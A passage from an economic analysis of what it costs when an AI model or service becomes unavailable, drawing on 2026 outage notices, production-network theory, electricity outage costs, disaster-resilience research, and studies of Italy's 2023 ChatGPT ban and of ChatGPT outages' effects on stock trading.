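The danger is greater if something breaks during the halt, because engineers would then have to repair code they did not write and may not understand well. A payment failure that once took an hour to fix might take a day, and the halt would be responsible for the extra downtime even though payments never used the model. The AWS engineers knew their own system and still spent hours on a fault for which they had no written procedure. The test leaves out this loss because it covers only a service's normal day, so anyone using it should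 also ask who repairs the service and with what tools.

### Services that failed in 2026 because a model did

Most of the detailed reports from 2026 on how far a model's failure spread come from coding tools, whose makers publish status notices. In February, 6% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 in Copilot failed over about an hour and a half, and automatic notices pointed users to other models, according to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2026). In July, Claude Fable 5 had errors for four and a half hours. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports an average error rate of 1.4% and a peak of about 31%, and says users could avoid the errors by choosing another model or letting Copilot choose.

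Another fault on 29 July affected both GitHub Copilot and Cursor, a code editor built around AI. In Copilot, the failure rate for Fable 5 peaked at 21%, but only 0.006% of all requests failed on average, according to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026). Cursor began reporting errors in Anthropic's models within 15 minutes of the start of GitHub's incident. Pingoru's *Elevated errors affecting Anthropic models* (2026), a copy of Cursor's status notice, classes the incident as critical and lists its length as 3 hours and 17 minutes.

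The two products probably suffered from the same fault at Anthropic, and the share of their traffic that goes to Anthropic's models may explain part of the difference. But the notices use different measures. GitHub published a failure rate, while Cursor gave a severity label and a duration, which are little help in estimating how many people lost work. Cursor also described errors across Claude models in general, so switching to another Claude model may not have helped its users.

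Another Cursor incident, on 5 August, is the closest these reports come to covering agents that run operations. Trouble with Anthropic's models affected Cursor's automations and cloud agents as well as its editor for six and a half hours, according to Pingoru's *Investigating service degradation* (2026). A programmer sees the error and can pick another model, but an automation running unattended overnight may not do its work until someone notices in the morning. The notice lists the incident as minor, which suggests that the agents were still partly working.

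In all these cases the service that failed was itself an AI product. Even for 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had trouble within hours of each other, International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* names one dependent service, Cursor. The Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) observed that, surprisingly, the world did not stop. None of these reports describes a payment network, airline or hospital stopping because a model did. This supports the sorting in the table, at least for interruptions of a few hours.

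The record of past faults is weaker evidence about a withdrawal, which may last for weeks, than about a short halt. Many of these faults were also partial, so a failed request might succeed on a second attempt, whereas every request to a withdrawn model fails. Software companies publish status notices because their customers expect them, but a bank whose internal agent stalled for an afternoon has little reason to tell anyone, so some failures of ordinary services have probably gone unreported.

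Ordinary platform faults disrupt a wider range of functions than halting one model would. On 9 February 2026, GitHub's website, code storage and Copilot all had trouble for about two hours (GitHub, 2026). Halting a single model would not directly cause such an outage, but it might cause something similar by accident. A month earlier, a configuration error during a model update disrupted chat across several products. Over 46 minutes, an average of 18% of Copilot requests failed, and at the worst point all of them did (GitHub, 2026). A sudden withdrawal would force many companies to make a similar update on the same day, with little time to test it, and some would probably break more than the feature that used the model.

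## What economic theory says about the cost of losing one input

Past outages don't show what withdrawing a model would cost, so an estimate has to start from theory. Economists often start with the rule that the damage from disrupting one input depends on how much the economy spends on it. This rule works well for small disruptions, but withdrawing a model removes all of it at once, and the loss then depends mainly on how easily people can replace it.

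### Hulten's theorem

Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, worked out how much an improvement in one industry adds to the output of the whole economy. He proved that the effect equals the improvement multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. Economists also apply the theorem to setbacks:

percentage change in output ≈ the input's sales as a share of GDP × percentage change in its productivity

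Suppose cloud providers' sales equal 1% of GDP, and a fault makes their services 5% less productive. Output then falls by about 0.05%.

The result depends on Hulten's assumption of competitive markets. A firm in such a market keeps buying an input until one more unit would earn only what it costs, so the price measures what the firm would lose if it had slightly less of the input. Economists can therefore use the price to estimate the loss from a small reduction without knowing who uses the input or what they would do without it. Industries' sales can add up to more than 100% of GDP because they include sales to other industries.

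The theorem does not hold for shocks of every size. If it did, anyone could use a developer's accounts to estimate the cost of withdrawing one of its models, and the estimate would nearly always be small because one model's revenue is a tiny fraction of GDP. The same method gives an absurd result for electricity.

### Large shocks to inputs that are hard to replace

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) compares electricity with the retailer Walmart. Each has sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, so under Hulten's theorem, equal shocks to them would reduce GDP equally, and losing either completely would reduce it by about 4%. But if Walmart closed, its customers would shop elsewhere, whereas without electricity most other businesses would stop too.

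The theorem fails here because it is a first-order approximation, which treats every unit lost as equally valuable. When electricity becomes scarce, buyers bid up its price because their freezers and tills don't work without it. Electricity's share of spending rises, and each further cut does more damage than the one before.

Economists describe how replaceable something is by its elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to alternatives when its relative price rises. If the elasticity is below one, the goods are complements, which people need together, and scarcity raises the scarce good's share of spending. If it is above one, they are substitutes, and the share falls. In Baqaee and Farhi's simplest example, where workers cannot move between industries, output after a shock to one good is

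output ÷ normal output = [λ × A^((θ − 1)/θ) + (1 − λ)]^(θ/(θ − 1))

where λ is the good's normal share of spending, A is the fraction of it still available and θ is the elasticity of substitution. The table applies this formula to a good with a 4% share.

| Cut in supply | Loss of output if hard to replace (θ = 0.5) | Loss of output if easy to replace (θ = 5) | Share × size of cut |
|---|---|---|---|
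| 10% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 26% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| 100% | All output | 5.0% | 4.0% |

Replaceability hardly matters for a 10% cut, and the simple multiplication is accurate, but it matters more than anything else when the cut is complete. The "all output" entry appears only because the formula has a single elasticity. In a real economy, people would fall back on candles and cash. The contrast between the two middle columns is still relevant to a shutdown, because withdrawing a model is a 100% cut.

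Some of the extra damage fades as people adjust. At an elasticity of 0.5, the term that amplifies the shock would be half as large if workers could move freely to where they were needed. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) models an economy in which firms cannot adjust at once and may default. One industry's failure can then cost far more than its share of GDP in the short run, but Hulten's theorem holds again once the economy reaches a new equilibrium.

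Baqaee and Farhi's evidence for large effects comes from the 1970s oil crises. They calculate that allowing for the rise in oil's share of spending almost triples the estimated loss of world output, from 0.23% to 0.61%. They also cite research that finds low elasticities of substitution between inputs over a business cycle, some close to zero.

Baqaee and Farhi note that competing firms within one industry sell products that are mostly substitutes, which softens the effect when one firm fails. Withdrawing one AI model among several resembles such a failure, because a customer who loses one text generator can use another. A regional cloud outage is closer to a power cut, because a business can't make up for a missing customer database by buying more of something else.

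Cloud providers also compete with each other, but one provider's failure is still costly because customers cannot practically switch during an outage. How replaceable a service is therefore depends on how long people have to replace it. Two clouds may be good substitutes for a company choosing next year's supplier, but useless as substitutes during an outage, when the company cannot reach its data. Customers can usually switch AI models faster than clouds, but a company that has spent months adapting its software to one model may find the others poor substitutes for weeks.

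This theory explains why the two kinds of event differ, but it doesn't estimate the cost of either. Baqaee and Farhi warn that inferring effects on the whole economy from measurements of individual firms can be hazardous. They also compare one equilibrium with another, which leaves out the hours staff spend waiting for a system to come back. The electricity industry has more experience estimating the cost of such hours.

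### What electricity interruptions cost by the hour

Grid planners use the value of lost load, measured in dollars per megawatt-hour that customers want but don't get, to decide how much to spend on preventing blackouts. Brattle Group's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) estimates this value for most of Texas, using survey answers from 2,991 households and about 1,700 businesses. Businesses gave the most likely total cost of a hypothetical outage, and households said whether they would pay a specified fee for backup power to avoid one.

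The second column of the table gives Brattle Group's estimates for an outage without warning on a weekday afternoon. Multiplying an estimate by the length of the outage gives the total cost for customers who would normally be using one megawatt.

| Length of outage | Cost per megawatt-hour | Total for one megawatt of demand | Compared with one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $35,685 | $35,685 | 1.0 |
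| 2 hours | $21,326 | $42,652 | 1.2 |
| 4 hours | $13,340 | $53,360 | 1.5 |
| 8 hours | $10,435 | $83,480 | 2.3 |
| 16 hours | $13,581 | $217,296 | 6.1 |

Scaling a loss by time can give an estimate that is too high or too low, even for the same service and customers. An eight-hour power outage costs 2.3 times as much as a one-hour outage, so multiplying the first hour's cost by eight would give more than three times the right answer. A likely reason is that some damage, such as a ruined batch or a crashed machine, happens only when the power first fails. But doubling the eight-hour cost to estimate a 16-hour outage would give a figure almost a quarter too low, perhaps because stocks spoil and businesses lose a second shift.

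The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the one-hour figure of roughly $25,000 to $53,000. They also vary widely by type of customer. A one-hour outage costs households about $4,000 per megawatt-hour, medium and large businesses about $23,000, and small businesses about $667,000. Brattle Group attributes the small-business figure to how little electricity these firms use, since even a moderate loss is large when divided by a small amount of electricity. Dividing losses from an AI outage by the number of failed requests would have the same effect. A law firm that sends ten requests a day could lose more per request than a marketing company that sends a million, and their bills would not show this difference.

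Brattle Group found that advance warning of an outage reduced its cost for every class of customer. The Los Angeles Times' *As Losses Mount, Companies Work Around Outages* describes how one food maker prepared during California's rolling blackouts in 2001. After hearing about the first day's blackouts on the news, El Burrito Mexican Food Products started its next shift at 2 a.m. and had packed the last of its salsa when the power went out at 10:20. Its founder said that losing the day's production would have cost $15,000 to $20,000. A machine shop caught by the first day's blackout lost at least $30,000. The food maker used the same amount of electricity, but earlier. A company that knew when an AI model would be withdrawn could also do its work with the model earlier.

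Evidence about interruptions of several days is much weaker. Brattle Group asked about outages of one and three days but considers the answers very uncertain, because the nature of the costs changes and few people have lived through such an outage. Australia's energy regulator commissioned a separate study, ACIL Allen's *Value of Customer Reliability for Widespread and Long Duration Outages*, which relies mainly on a model of the economy. So even an industry that has studied interruptions for decades does not just extend its hourly figures to cover weeks.

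Power cuts are also a better guide to cloud outages than to model withdrawals, because a shop in a blackout cannot buy power from another supplier through the same dead cable. Research on disasters is more useful for a withdrawal, because it measures what people manage to do after losing something they depend on.

### Economic resilience and its cost

Adam Rose (2018), in *Measuring Economic Resilience to Disasters*, defines economic resilience partly as the efficient use of whatever resources remain after a shock. The definition covers only what people do after the disaster strikes, although they can prepare beforehand, for example by finding a second supplier. Rose, an economist at the University of Southern California, measures resilience as the share of the largest possible loss that people avoid:

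resilience = loss avoided ÷ largest possible loss

Rose's best-known example is the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center. Rose (2021) calculates that direct business interruption would have cost $58.4 billion if all of the more than 1,100 firms in the area had gone out of business. But 95% of them relocated, most within two to four months, and the loss was $16.1 billion, which was $42.3 billion, or 72%, lower. He also cites an estimate that rerouting ships, using up stocks and rescheduling production could prevent up to 66% of the loss from a nine-month closure of a major American port.

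These percentages depend heavily on the worst case chosen for comparison. Few people would expect every firm near the World Trade Center to close for good, and a milder worst case would give a lower percentage for the same actual loss. The 72% figure therefore can't be assumed to be typical and applied to AI. Rose's work is more useful here for its method and its list of ways businesses cope.

Several tactics in Rose (2022) have obvious counterparts when a model disappears. They include substitution and recapture, which already count towards net loss, and resource isolation, which means changing part of the business so that it runs without the missing input. For example, a company might remove an AI summary from a form that otherwise works. *Economic Resilience of the Firm* (Dormady, Roa-Henriquez and Rose, 2019) includes such tactics in an equation for a firm's output, using the same kind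 of elasticities as Baqaee and Farhi. Both theories therefore imply that a firm can avoid most of the loss when the missing input has good substitutes.

Sue Wing and Rose (2020) apply this approach to power cuts and shift some attention from the electricity supplier to what its customers do. A similar shift would help with AI, because a developer can report how long its model was unavailable, but only its customers know what they did in the meantime.

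Coping can be expensive, however. USC Price School's *New research method provides deeper insights into the cost of power outages* describes a study, co-written by Rose, of a hypothetical two-week blackout around Chicago. The blackout would reduce the area's GDP by up to $17.1 billion, with more than 70% of the loss coming from coping costs such as portable generators and hotel rooms. Commonwealth Edison, the local electricity company, helped fund the study, and Rose says such estimates help utilities justify spending on reliability. Even so, the study is a good reason to count the cost of substitution.

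### The net-loss formula

The parts of net loss fit into one formula:

net loss = V × T × (1 − s) × (1 − r) + K

V is the daily value of the work that depends on the stopped system, and T is the number of days the system is stopped. People keep a share s of that value by using substitutes, and later recapture a share r of the remainder. K is the one-off cost of switching. If a substitute costs more to run each day, the extra expense reduces s.

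Substitution is counted first because people only need to make up work that substitutes didn't do. If a firm keeps 60% of the value by substitution and later recaptures half of the rest, it loses 20% (0.4 × 0.5). Without switching costs, Rose's measure of resilience would be 80%.

This example is invented and uses round numbers for easy arithmetic. A one-day cloud outage disrupts $1,000,000 of business at a group of companies. They keep 10% of it going on paper and by phone, and make up half of the rest over the following week. Separately, a developer withdraws a model for 18 days. The model supports $100,000 of work a day, and the companies keep 90% of that work going with other models and their own staff. They make up none of the lost work later and spend $50,000 on switching.

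| Event | V | T | s | r | K | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud outage | $1,000,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | $0 | $450,000 |
| Model withdrawal with good substitutes | $100,000 | 18 | 0.9 | 0 | $50,000 | $230,000 |
| Model withdrawal with no substitutes | $100,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 | $50,000 | $1,850,000 |

The withdrawal with good substitutes lasts 18 times as long as the outage and costs about half as much. Multiplying the outage's daily loss by 18 would predict $8.1 million, 35 times too high. Most of this error comes from V, because the outage stops ten times as much business each day. If the model supported $1,000,000 of work a day, the withdrawal would cost $1.85 million and the prediction would still be more than four times too high, because the companies keep much more of their work during the withdrawal than during the outage.

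The last row describes companies that spend $50,000 trying to switch and find that nothing else can do the job. They lose $1.85 million, about four times as much as in the cloud outage. So a withdrawal is cheaper than an outage only when users have a substitute that works.

An economy's quick recovery from a short outage can also lead a minister to underestimate the cost of a permanent withdrawal. With good substitutes, the companies lose $10,000 a day after paying to switch, so the withdrawal costs more than the one-day outage once it has lasted over 40 days. After a year it has cost $3.7 million, about eight times as much as the outage. Without substitutes, it costs more than the outage after four days.

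The formula probably exaggerates the cost over very long periods, because s changes as companies find better replacements and developers release new models. A loss of $10,000 a day in the second month may shrink to almost nothing by the second year. The early days can be much worse than the average. Suppose the companies in the example had no replacement ready and needed three days to install one. They would lose $300,000 in that time, $150,000 over the remaining 15 days and $50,000 in switching costs. The total of $500,000 is more than double the original estimate and slightly more than the cost of the cloud outage. Having a tested second model before the withdrawal would save them $270,000.

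### The least known parameters

The share kept by substitution, s, is the least well known of the five, and small errors in it change the estimate a lot. The 18-day withdrawal costs $230,000 if the companies keep 90% of the value, but $410,000 if they keep 80% and $140,000 if they keep 95%. The daily loss is proportional to the share they fail to keep, so lowering s from 0.9 to 0.8 doubles it. An average for all users would also hide large differences, because a student who wants help with an essay has many alternatives, while a laboratory whose results depend on one model may have none.

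V is nearly as uncertain. Developers know their revenue, but it is a poor measure of V because customers presumably pay less than the work is worth to them, or they wouldn't buy the service. The wages of everyone who uses a model are also a poor measure, because most of these people could still do much of their jobs without it.

An analyst also has to define V and s consistently. Suppose a programmer produces $1,000 of work a day with a model and $800 without it. If V is the whole day's work, then V is $1,000, s is 0.8 and the loss is $200. If V is only what the model adds, then V is $200, s is zero unless another tool helps, and the loss is again $200. Mixing the two definitions gives a loss of $40 (V of $200 and s of 0.8) or $1,000 (V of $1,000 and s of zero), so two analysts who agree on the facts could publish estimates that differ by a factor of 25.

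Less is known about r for AI work than for factories, where managers can count unfilled orders. Even for electricity, Brattle Group lists production made up after an outage among the effects that are difficult to capture. The example sets r to zero, which is probably too pessimistic. Companies that can still do 90% of their work for 18 days fall behind by less than two days' work, and some could clear that backlog with overtime. If they recaptured half of it, the loss would fall to $140,000. Companies without substitutes would be 18 days behind, and few have enough spare capacity to catch up.

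K is easier to measure, at least afterwards, because companies can add up the hours their engineers spent on the change. T may be unknown when a shutdown begins, but an authority can calculate the loss for several possible lengths.

One company can switch to a competing model without affecting that model's price or speed, but thousands of companies switching on the same day might overload it. The economy could then keep a smaller share of the value than each company would keep if it switched alone. A company can measure its own first-day s by turning a model off for a day and recording what its staff still get done, but measuring s for all companies together requires the model to become unavailable to all of them at once.

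## Measured effects when an AI service became unavailable

Accidental outages have cut off all users of an AI service at once, and in 2023 an order from Italy's privacy regulator made one unavailable across the country. Economists treat such events as natural experiments, in which one group loses the service for reasons outside its control and a similar group that still has it shows what would probably have happened otherwise. Most studies of the Italian ban use a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the group that kept access from the change in the group that lost it. If coding output fell by 10% in Italy and 4% in France in the same week, the method would attribute a fall of six percentage points to the ban.

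### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, shortly after a security flaw exposed some users' chat histories. OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses from ChatGPT the next day and restored access on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for users to object to their data being used for training. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found no earlier press report that hinted at a ban, so users had no chance to prepare.

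GitHub Copilot, which also ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy during the ChatGPT ban. People there could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

### Three estimates of coding output

GitHub records the time of every public action, which makes programmers unusually easy to study. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the source of the best-known estimate, compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. It reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and then returned to normal.

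"Output" here means releases, the finished versions of a program that developers publish for others to install. On a normal day, about 2.4% of users who listed an employer or other organisation published one, and the ban cut that share by 1.2 percentage points. The sample included roughly 960 such users in Italy, so the 50% drop amounts to about 23 missing releases over two days, counting at most one per person per day. The margin of error on the drop runs from about 10% to 90%. Total activity and code contributions did not change significantly, and users who listed no organisation showed no effect. One of the 16 estimates of the ban's effect in the main results is statistically significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce.

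Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used data on over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and covered the four working days before and after the ban began. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, except that Italians became less likely to close issues (bug reports or requests for changes). Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their code. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took them a long time to fix, or had been distracting them.

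A third study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), also found a loss. It followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including all four weeks of the ban, and counted their new projects, code changes and proposals to merge code. It estimates that the ban reduced the total by 6.4%, with a margin of error from roughly 2% to 10%.

| Study | Time compared | Measure | Effect of the ban |
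|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Monday and Tuesday before and after | Chance of publishing a release in a day, for users listing an organisation | Down about 50% |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Four working days before and after | Chance of producing any output in a day | No significant change |
| Bonabi and colleagues | Eight weeks before, four weeks during | Number of code contributions in a week | Down 6.4% |

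The 50% result and the later null result conflict less than they seem to, because the first paper's broader measures did not change significantly either. The disagreement between the second and third studies is harder to explain. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too short to capture the effect on software development, which proceeds in cycles of design, testing and feedback. But their weekly estimates show the largest fall, 7.9%, in the first week of the ban, the week Kreitmeir and Raschky studied, so the length of the study can't be the main reason for the disagreement.

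The studies' different measures may explain part of the gap. If a developer makes four code changes in a day instead of six, Bonabi and colleagues' count falls by a third, but Kreitmeir and Raschky's main measure still records the developer as active. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they used counts, so the gap may also come from the choice of users and comparison countries.

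The studies also differ on beginners, whose output fell by 15.2% in Bonabi and colleagues' study but rose in Kreitmeir and Raschky's. Kreitmeir and Raschky classed anyone who had joined GitHub since 2017 as less experienced, which was about half their sample. Bonabi and colleagues classed only the newest quarter as novices, so someone with five years on GitHub could be a beginner in one study and not in the other. These definitions may explain some of the difference in results, but not why the effects went in opposite directions.

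The ban probably reduced public coding by at most about 10%, and may not have reduced it at all. All three studies leave out private company code, where most paid programming takes place.

### Time spent getting round the ban

Italians quickly began looking for ways around the ban. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches about VPNs jumped on the first working day and faded over the next three. Use of Tor bridges, which are hidden entry points to a network for anonymous browsing, rose by about 9% over the week. The economists concluded that developers probably lost output because they were busy restoring access. They inferred this from the timing, since the data don't show whether the people who searched for VPNs were the ones who published less.

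If output recovered because people used VPNs to get the same model back, the fall was mostly a one-off switching cost (K in the net-loss formula). The recovery would then be weak evidence of how well they could work without the model. A VPN cannot reach a model that its developer has switched off everywhere, so the two-day recovery in Italy is no reason to expect one after a withdrawal.

People who got round the ban also make its measured effect smaller, because they count as having lost ChatGPT when they still had it. Bonabi and colleagues tried to check for this by looking only at the first week, when they assumed few people would have set up a VPN, and found similar results. The jump in searches on the first working day makes that assumption doubtful.

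Researchers also disagree about which other tools Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues give later European launch dates, July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude. Copilot was available for a fee. To test whether developers switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages it did not. Output fell by 5.2% in the first group and 8.5% in the second. They consider these figures similar and conclude that few people switched. However, switching would also make the fall smaller in the first group, and the estimates are too imprecise to show whether it did.

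### Italian share prices during the ban

Bertomeu and colleagues compared the stock market performance of 228 Italian companies with that of 228 similar ones elsewhere in Europe. They identified information and professional, scientific and technical services as the industries whose tasks ChatGPT could most easily help with. During the ban, Italian companies in these industries underperformed by around 9%. Smaller and younger companies also did about 7% worse than larger and older ones.

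The 9% figure (8.7% in the main estimate) combines two comparisons, one within Italy and one abroad, and does not measure a fall in price. Exposed Italian companies fell about 4% behind other Italian companies, while exposed companies elsewhere in Europe gained 4.7% on other companies in their countries during the same weeks. More than half of the 9% therefore comes from the relative gain outside Italy. That part is an effect of the ban only if exposed Italian companies would have made the same gain without it.

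Even a correct estimate would not measure lost output, because a share price reflects the profits that investors expect over many years. If a company is worth 20 times its annual profit, losing all of its profit for four weeks because of the ban would justify a fall of only about 0.4% in its share price. The estimated effect is about 20 times as large, so most of it must reflect something other than work lost in April 2023.

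Investors may have feared stricter European rules on AI or a longer ban, since they widely expected ChatGPT to return but did not know when. If fear of a long ban had depressed the shares, the shares should have recovered when the ban ended, but Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable reversal over the following two months. They suggest that the episode had damaged confidence in these companies' long-run prospects. The shares may instead have fallen for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. The estimates give large companies more weight, so bad news at a few of them could have a big effect. Bertomeu and colleagues found that the same industries had not underperformed after a credit-rating agency lowered its outlook for Italy in 2022, which makes a general sensitivity to bad national news less likely.

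They found that the ban had no significant effect on the Italian market as a whole. One explanation they offer is that it protected large established companies from smaller rivals that were using ChatGPT to catch up. If so, part of the loss to exposed companies was a gain to others rather than a cost to society.

Bertomeu told his university, WashU, that the data show what can go wrong when regulators act without a cost-benefit analysis. Such an analysis would need an estimate of lost output, which the share prices don't provide.

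The same research contains better evidence on output. Bertomeu and colleagues compared financial analysts based in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian companies, so news about a company would affect both groups. During the ban, analysts in Italy became 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast in a given month. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), adds that their reports showed fewer signs of AI-generated text and their forecasts became less accurate. The cost of these changes is still unclear, since an investor who missed a forecast from an analyst in Italy could often read a foreign one.

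### ChatGPT outages and stock trading

Outages are shorter than the ban but more numerous, and users can't get around them with a VPN. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading in US shares declined significantly during eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023, which lasted from 18 minutes to four hours. The university where they did the research has published two different figures for the decline. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, puts it at roughly 10% of average volume, and Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, at roughly 6%.

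Trading fell markedly only about 30 minutes after ChatGPT stopped working, according to Chong, which suggests that investors were using it to digest information rather than to place orders. Volume also fell more for companies that had just released news. These patterns make coincidence less likely, but eight outages are a small sample no matter how many stocks the researchers follow, and a few quiet afternoons could noticeably change the average.

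*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines 21 outages from 2023 and 2024 and covers only retail investors, meaning individuals who trade for themselves. It compares each five-minute interval during an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Retail trading volume was 5.6% lower during outages, and the number of retail trades was 6.3% lower.

When an outage prevents a trade, the economic loss is only what the buyer and seller would have gained from the exchange, not the full value of the trade. An investor who cannot buy $10,000 of shares still has the $10,000, and the seller still has the shares. If the investor waits for ChatGPT to return and buys an hour later, the loss is even smaller, although the delayed purchase still lowers the volume recorded during the outage.

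Some of the missing trades may have been mistakes. A study by He found that markets worked better in some respects without ChatGPT: the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed by 2.5%, and prices became 9% less volatile. She attributes this to ChatGPT giving many people similar answers, which leads them to overreact together. Cheng and colleagues also saw prices move less during outages, but took it as a sign that fewer well-informed investors were trading. They conclude that trading with AI's help makes share prices more accurate in the long run. The two studies therefore disagree on whether the lost trading was worth having, and measuring volume more precisely would not settle the question.

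*Generative AI and Asset Management* uses ChatGPT outages to help test whether AI improves the returns of hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy clients. A fuller version of the paper estimates that funds using generative AI earn 2–4% a year more than funds that don't, after adjusting for risk. A fund that loses its AI tools might lose this advantage, but much of the money would go to the investors on the other side of its trades, so the fund's loss could overstate the cost to the economy as a whole.

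Cheng told Lee that people needn't fear one tool's outage shutting down the market, because large institutions use several tools. Neither trading study tests this claim directly. He acknowledges that if investors switched to other AI tools during an outage, her estimates probably understate the effect of generative AI as a whole. This is an advantage when estimating the cost of withdrawing a model, because the relevant loss is what remains after users switch.

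Lu, Xu and Vulicevic's *Do LLMs Make Markets More Efficient?* (March 2026), summarised in LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, compares how share prices react to company news when ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are working and when they are down. Data from three providers could in principle separate the effect of losing one service from that of losing several. This distinction matters because services sometimes fail together, as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok did in September 2026, according to the OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026). However, the speed at which prices absorb news measures market efficiency, and converting it into an economic loss would require further assumptions.

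### Coding output during recent outages

No published study appears to have measured how much code people produced during the 2025 and 2026 outages of Claude, ChatGPT or coding assistants. This is a serious gap because programmers are among the heaviest users of these services. The nearest evidence comes from a diary study of people working without AI and from studies that gave programmers an AI tool instead of taking it away.

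Evidence on how AI affects programmers' productivity is mixed. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of theory, estimates and evidence, describes the productivity gains in natural experiments on programming as modest overall. One study it covers links generative AI to a 2.4% rise in code changes. Among field experiments that gave AI to randomly chosen developers, some showed no significant change in accepted code and others showed a significant increase, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), which examines Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and a similar version of Copilot.

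In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 developers who knew their projects well. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time. The group was small and the tools are now old, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about current agents. The mistaken belief is more relevant to outages, because if a survey had asked these developers how a day without AI would affect their work, they would have said it would slow them down, even though the trial found they worked faster without it.

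The gains measured in adoption studies also can't simply be used to estimate the loss when a tool becomes unavailable. Developers who have never used an agent have working habits that don't depend on one, but after a year of using one, a developer may have taken on more projects than one person can maintain by hand. That developer could lose more on the first day without the agent than they gained on the first day with it.

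Researchers could use GitHub's public records to study a recent outage, with users of other providers' tools as the comparison group. Choosing a measure would be the hard part, because an agent can make dozens of small code changes in an hour. The number of changes could drop sharply during an outage while the amount of useful software fell much less. Researchers would also need to keep counting for some days afterwards to see how much work the developers made up.

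### From a whole service to one model

The delayed fall in share trading and the drop in Italian analysts' forecasts are good evidence that people had come to depend on a service in the short run. These studies do not show what people would lose if a developer withdrew one model and kept its others running.

When ChatGPT fails completely, its users lose access to every model in it, along with their saved conversations and files. If only one model is withdrawn, they can choose another from the same menu. The trading studies' estimates are therefore probably too high to use as the cost of withdrawing a model, at least for everyday tasks, but they could be too low for someone whose work needs the best model available.

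Italy's ban removed less, in one respect, than withdrawing a model would. A withdrawn model disappears from every product that uses it, including other companies' software, but the ban did not cover Copilot. A business that had built OpenAI's models into its own systems might have noticed nothing in April 2023, but it would have to act at once if those models were withdrawn.

The studies also can't show how much of the loss would persist once users had settled on a replacement. The trading studies cover hours and the Italian studies four weeks at most, after which users regained access to a model they already knew.

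### How far heavier use has dated the results

ChatGPT was four months old when Italy blocked it. By November 2023 it had about 100 million weekly users, according to a company figure that Kreitmeir and Raschky cite, and by mid-2025 it had 700 million, according to He. An average effect measured in 2023 therefore reflects a much smaller user base, though the loss from an outage has not necessarily grown sevenfold since then.

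All three GitHub studies average over everyone in the sample, including people who had never used ChatGPT. If a quarter of Italian developers used it in 2023, an average fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of about 26% per user. If 80% of developers used such a service today, the same fall per user would produce an average fall of about 20%. These usage shares are invented, but they show that the average effect today could be about three times the 2023 figure even if no user had become more dependent on AI.

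Dependence has probably also grown, because agents now edit files and run tests by themselves, whereas in 2023 a developer typically pasted a question into a chat window and copied back the answer. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* notes that earlier research mostly covered assistants inside code editors. The 2023 results are least informative about agents that work unattended.

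Substitutes have also improved since then. An Italian developer in April 2023 had at most a few alternatives to ChatGPT, while a developer in 2026 can choose among several strong models, often inside one product. In the net-loss formula, V has risen, and s for the loss of one service has probably risen too. The 2023 estimates can't show which change is larger. Someone estimating the cost of a shutdown today could reuse these studies' methods, but neither the 6.4% nor the finding of no overall effect is a reliable forecast.

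## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on US government orders. It kept all its other models running, whereas Italy's ban and ChatGPT's outages cut users off from a whole service. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls this the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. It is therefore the closest real example of a model withdrawal, and there is some data on what customers did instead.

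### From release to restoration

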